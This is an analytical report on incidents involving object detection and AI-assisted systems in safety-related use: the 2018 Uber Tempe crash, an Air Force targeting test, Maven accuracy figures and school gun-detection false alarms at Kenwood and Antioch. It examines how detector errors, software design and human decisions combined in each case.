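When Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, YOLOv8x still missed 11% to 18% of the objects. If the detector produces no box for 15% of the objects in some condition, no threshold can limit misses in that condition to 10%.

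## Accident and incident reports from safety-related use

A benchmark can measure how often a detector misses objects or gives misleading scores, but not what happens when people or software act on its output. Accident and incident reports describe those consequences. The harm may come from the detector, the software that uses its output or a human decision, so an investigator has to separate the three.

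### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the system's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

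The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", so the crash is not a test of a camera detector alone. The NTSB's timeline lists radar or lidar, never a camera, as the source of each classification.

The software predicted an object's path partly from its class. It assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, and combined this goal with the vehicle's earlier positions (its tracking history). It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated that object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

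| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle (lidar) | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle (lidar) | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle (lidar) | stationary |
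| 2.5 | bicycle (lidar) | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other (lidar) | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software never predicted that the woman crossing the road would keep crossing. At an assumed walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, she would have covered 3.6 metres, most of the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. Software that kept her earlier positions could have used them to predict that she would enter the car's path, even while misclassifying her.

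At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible and the system detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over, without alerting the operator. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

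By the end of that second, the system could not avoid the collision within its limits on automatic braking. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The system could have stopped the car within its own braking limits if it had made a correct prediction when it first classified the woman as a bicycle. It could decelerate at up to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could grow by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 45 mph, or 20 metres a second, the car would need 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It would travel about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stopped, 42 in total. The recorded speeds imply that the car was nearly 50 metres away at that first classification, and about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency, which was too late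 to stop in time.

The operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene. Video shows she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone, 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She had been looking there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

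The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to prevent the complacency that develops when people supervise automation. Arizona's oversight of testing was also insufficient. The pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk, and blood tests showed drugs that can impair judgement. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving.

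The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. This resembles the reliance on context in the controlled experiments, but the report leaves open how it arose. A network could have learned to expect pedestrians at crosswalks, or engineers could have written this expectation into the software. The NTSB also notes that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The rules for predicting paths therefore cannot fully explain why it never classified her as one.

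The timeline includes no class scores, so it does not show whether "pedestrian" was a close second or scored very low. It also does not show what the camera software contributed. The woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact in the recordings from two forward cameras, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

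Three of Uber's later changes did not require a more accurate classifier: keeping an object's tracking history when its class changes, braking as hard as the limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable, and leaving Volvo's safety systems available.

### A US Air Force test, 2021

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile viewed from an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles viewed from almost directly above, using data from a different sensor. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its accuracy at 90%. He attributed the errors to the training data rather than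 the algorithm.

If 90% was the average score, this is an extreme case of the overconfidence that calibration studies measure when conditions change. Someone checking only the scores would have seen no sign of a problem.

Simpson gave these figures in a talk, without published data. His account does not include the number of images, the accuracy before the change or the type of network. It also leaves unclear whether the 25% reflects missed missiles, false detections or wrong classes. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is impossible to tell from this result how much of the drop came from the angle.

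Defense One described a test with data from another sensor, not use in the field. Later retellings have made the test sound more realistic. In 2026, for example, Air Force Times wrote that the program was about 25% accurate "in real conditions".

### Accuracy figures for Maven

The same article repeats older figures for Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data, so these figures also do not measure a camera detector alone.

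These figures are out of date, since they describe the software of about two years ago. They are also hard to interpret, because an accuracy of 60% could mean that Maven missed 40% of the objects or that it found all of them and misidentified 40%. An analyst checking Maven's results could correct a wrong class but might never look at an area where it found nothing. The figures also do not show whether Maven's confidence scores fell along with its accuracy in bad weather.

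Air Force Times cited the figures in an article about a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 168 people on 28 February 2026. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had not given an official explanation when the article appeared, but sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not include the school. If so, a more accurate detector might not have prevented the strike, because the error was in a record of the building's use.

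### Kenwood High School, October 2025

False alarms are easier to study in school security, where the same software runs on thousands of cameras. Omnilert sells software that searches footage from existing cameras for objects that look like guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), alerts above a set threshold are meant to go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who pass them to school security if they seem real, and school officials are then meant to decide whether to involve the police.

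On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The software flagged a possible gun, but he had only a bag of crisps. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
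| 7:05 to 7:06 | two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | the first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. There was no gun.

Omnilert's reviewer made the same mistake as the software. A company spokesman told the local news outlet The Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so staff verified it and forwarded it to the district. The three people who reviewed it next corrected the error within two minutes, but the principal then reported the alert they had already cancelled.

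Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how this happened. According to The Banner, the office reported in November 2025 that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the image. The principal noticed that the alert had been cancelled only after contacting the police. Investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year.

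The uncertainty about the object also seems to have been lost as the report was passed on. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal told the school's police officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon. The first patrol officer to arrive, however, was responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

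### The bag, the hand and the score

People involved in the Kenwood case disagree about which features led to the alert. Omnilert's spokesman attributed it to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general attributed it to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and denied that the software had detected a bag of crisps as a threat. Investigators described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly past Allen's fingers, near his hip or pocket. In Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025), Allen recalls holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

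Both official explanations are plausible, but the published accounts describe no test that could decide between them. People looking at the image can judge what looks like a gun to them, but the network may have responded to something else. Omnilert did not release the image, citing its privacy policy.

The inspector general's conclusion about race needs similar caution. Allen is Black, and his family suspected that this had contributed to the alert. According to The Banner, the office found that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. But a network can respond to skin tone in the pixels even if nobody gives it a label for race. One false alarm cannot establish bias or rule it out, so researchers would need to compare false-alarm rates for people of different skin tones holding the same objects.

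The alert's confidence score is known only from an allegation in a lawsuit that Allen and the three friends who were with him filed in November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint alleges that the score was 90%. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in the district since 2023 had required a call to the police. If 90% was typical, the scores were far higher than the probability of a real threat, as expected from the earlier arithmetic for rare guns. However, the scores of the other alerts are not public.

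Some reports treat the inspector general's figure as a false-alarm rate. For example, The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* states that 99% of the alerts were false positives. But an alert can correctly identify a gun and still not require the police, for example if the gun belongs to an officer on duty. It is also unclear whether an alert for a toy gun should count as false. The security director of another Maryland district, Charles County, told The Banner that his schools had had no false positives with Omnilert. He also described contacting parents when the system flagged students who were playing with toy weapons, so he apparently did not count those alerts as false.

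A low error rate can still produce many false alarms when there are many cameras. In *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so at that rate each camera would produce a false alarm about once every two years. A month-long test of one camera would probably find none.

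### The lawsuit and the replies

The four students filed their case on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by one of the organisations representing them, lists the main claims. The students allege that police unlawfully stopped and searched them and handcuffed all four, that schools lacked adequate procedures to prevent armed responses to false alerts, and that Omnilert was negligent in providing its service. They want damages and a court order that bars the district from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has better procedures and training. The court has not ruled on any of these allegations.

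Omnilert had earlier told CBS News that its system "operated as designed", according to *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. After the lawsuit, it apologised for the students' fear in a statement to WMAR-2 News and defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained people, saying that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. The superintendent at the time of the incident had said that the program did what it was supposed to do, which was to alert people so they could check.

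This defence is reasonable only if a false alarm does little harm. Suppose missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as having someone review an image for a minute. Under the earlier rule for weighing errors, the system should send every image with a gun probability above 0.01% for review. But if an alarm brings armed officers, and that is 1,000 times as bad as the review, the threshold rises to about 9%. A threshold that makes sense when people reliably stop false alarms can therefore be far too low when a cancelled alert still reaches the police. Charles County sends its alerts only to its security team, which lowers this risk without changing the detector.

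### Antioch High School and the Florida clarinet

On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alarm, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student and then himself. The school also had Omnilert's system, but it did not raise an alarm before the shooting.

In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. In its account of the complaint, NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* quotes a school district spokesman as saying that the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read and to activate that alarm", and Omnilert's chief executive as acknowledging that the system "does not work perfectly all the time".

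The spokesman's explanation is consistent with several failures. If no camera had a view of the gun, no detector could have found it, and the remedy would be more cameras or a search at the entrance. If the gun was visible but covered only a few pixels, the detector may have produced no box, and a camera with higher resolution might have helped. If the detector produced a box with a score just below the threshold, a lower threshold would have triggered the alarm. The video and the detector's unfiltered output could show which failure occurred, but the public explanation includes neither.

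In the complaint, the student's lawyers also allege that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning that the system could produce false alerts and needed people to verify them. The complaint makes claims against Omnilert for product liability, negligent misrepresentation and breaches of Tennessee's consumer protection law. These are also allegations, and changes to a website would not show how accurate the software was.

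Human reviewers can also fail to stop a false alarm. According to press accounts, a Florida middle school went into lockdown in December 2025 after a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet as a gun and the company's reviewers passed the alert on. The student was reportedly wearing a military costume and holding the clarinet like a rifle. The costume and pose could have influenced the reviewers, and perhaps the network, but the reports do not show how much the clarinet, the costume and the pose each contributed to the detection.

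### Identifying the feature after an incident

In principle, investigators could test competing explanations such as those at Kenwood. They would need the original frame, the version of the software that processed it and the ability to run it again. They could then replace the bag with a plain one, or change the position of the fingers, and compare the scores. Suppose the original frame scores 0.90:

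| Change to the frame | Scores if the hand mattered most | Scores if the bag mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| plain grey bag, same hand | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| same bag, relaxed hand | 0.20 | 0.84 |

These scores are invented to illustrate how results would differ under the two explanations. A real test would need many versions of each change, because artefacts from a single edit could affect the score. It would also need to change other parts of the scene, such as the bench and the shadows, because the cause may be something neither Omnilert nor the inspector general considered.

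The NTSB had better access than the public has had in the school cases. Uber gave it the recorded classes, predicted paths and planned actions, and a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB could use these to trace how changes of class led to wrong predictions and late braking, but identifying the features behind each class would have required experiments on the classifier itself.

Incident reports also distort how often each kind of error seems to occur. If the Kenwood principal had noticed the cancellation, the false alarm would have remained one of thousands that the public never heard about. Missed guns are even harder to count than false alarms, which at least appear as alerts in the system's log. A missed gun leaves no record unless someone finds or fires it, so a low number of known misses may only mean that few people carried guns or that nobody noticed the guns.

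A school district can measure the miss rate directly by having staff carry replica guns past its cameras when the building is empty. Staff would need to vary the distance, the lighting and how they hold the replica, and record every pass, including those that produce no alert.
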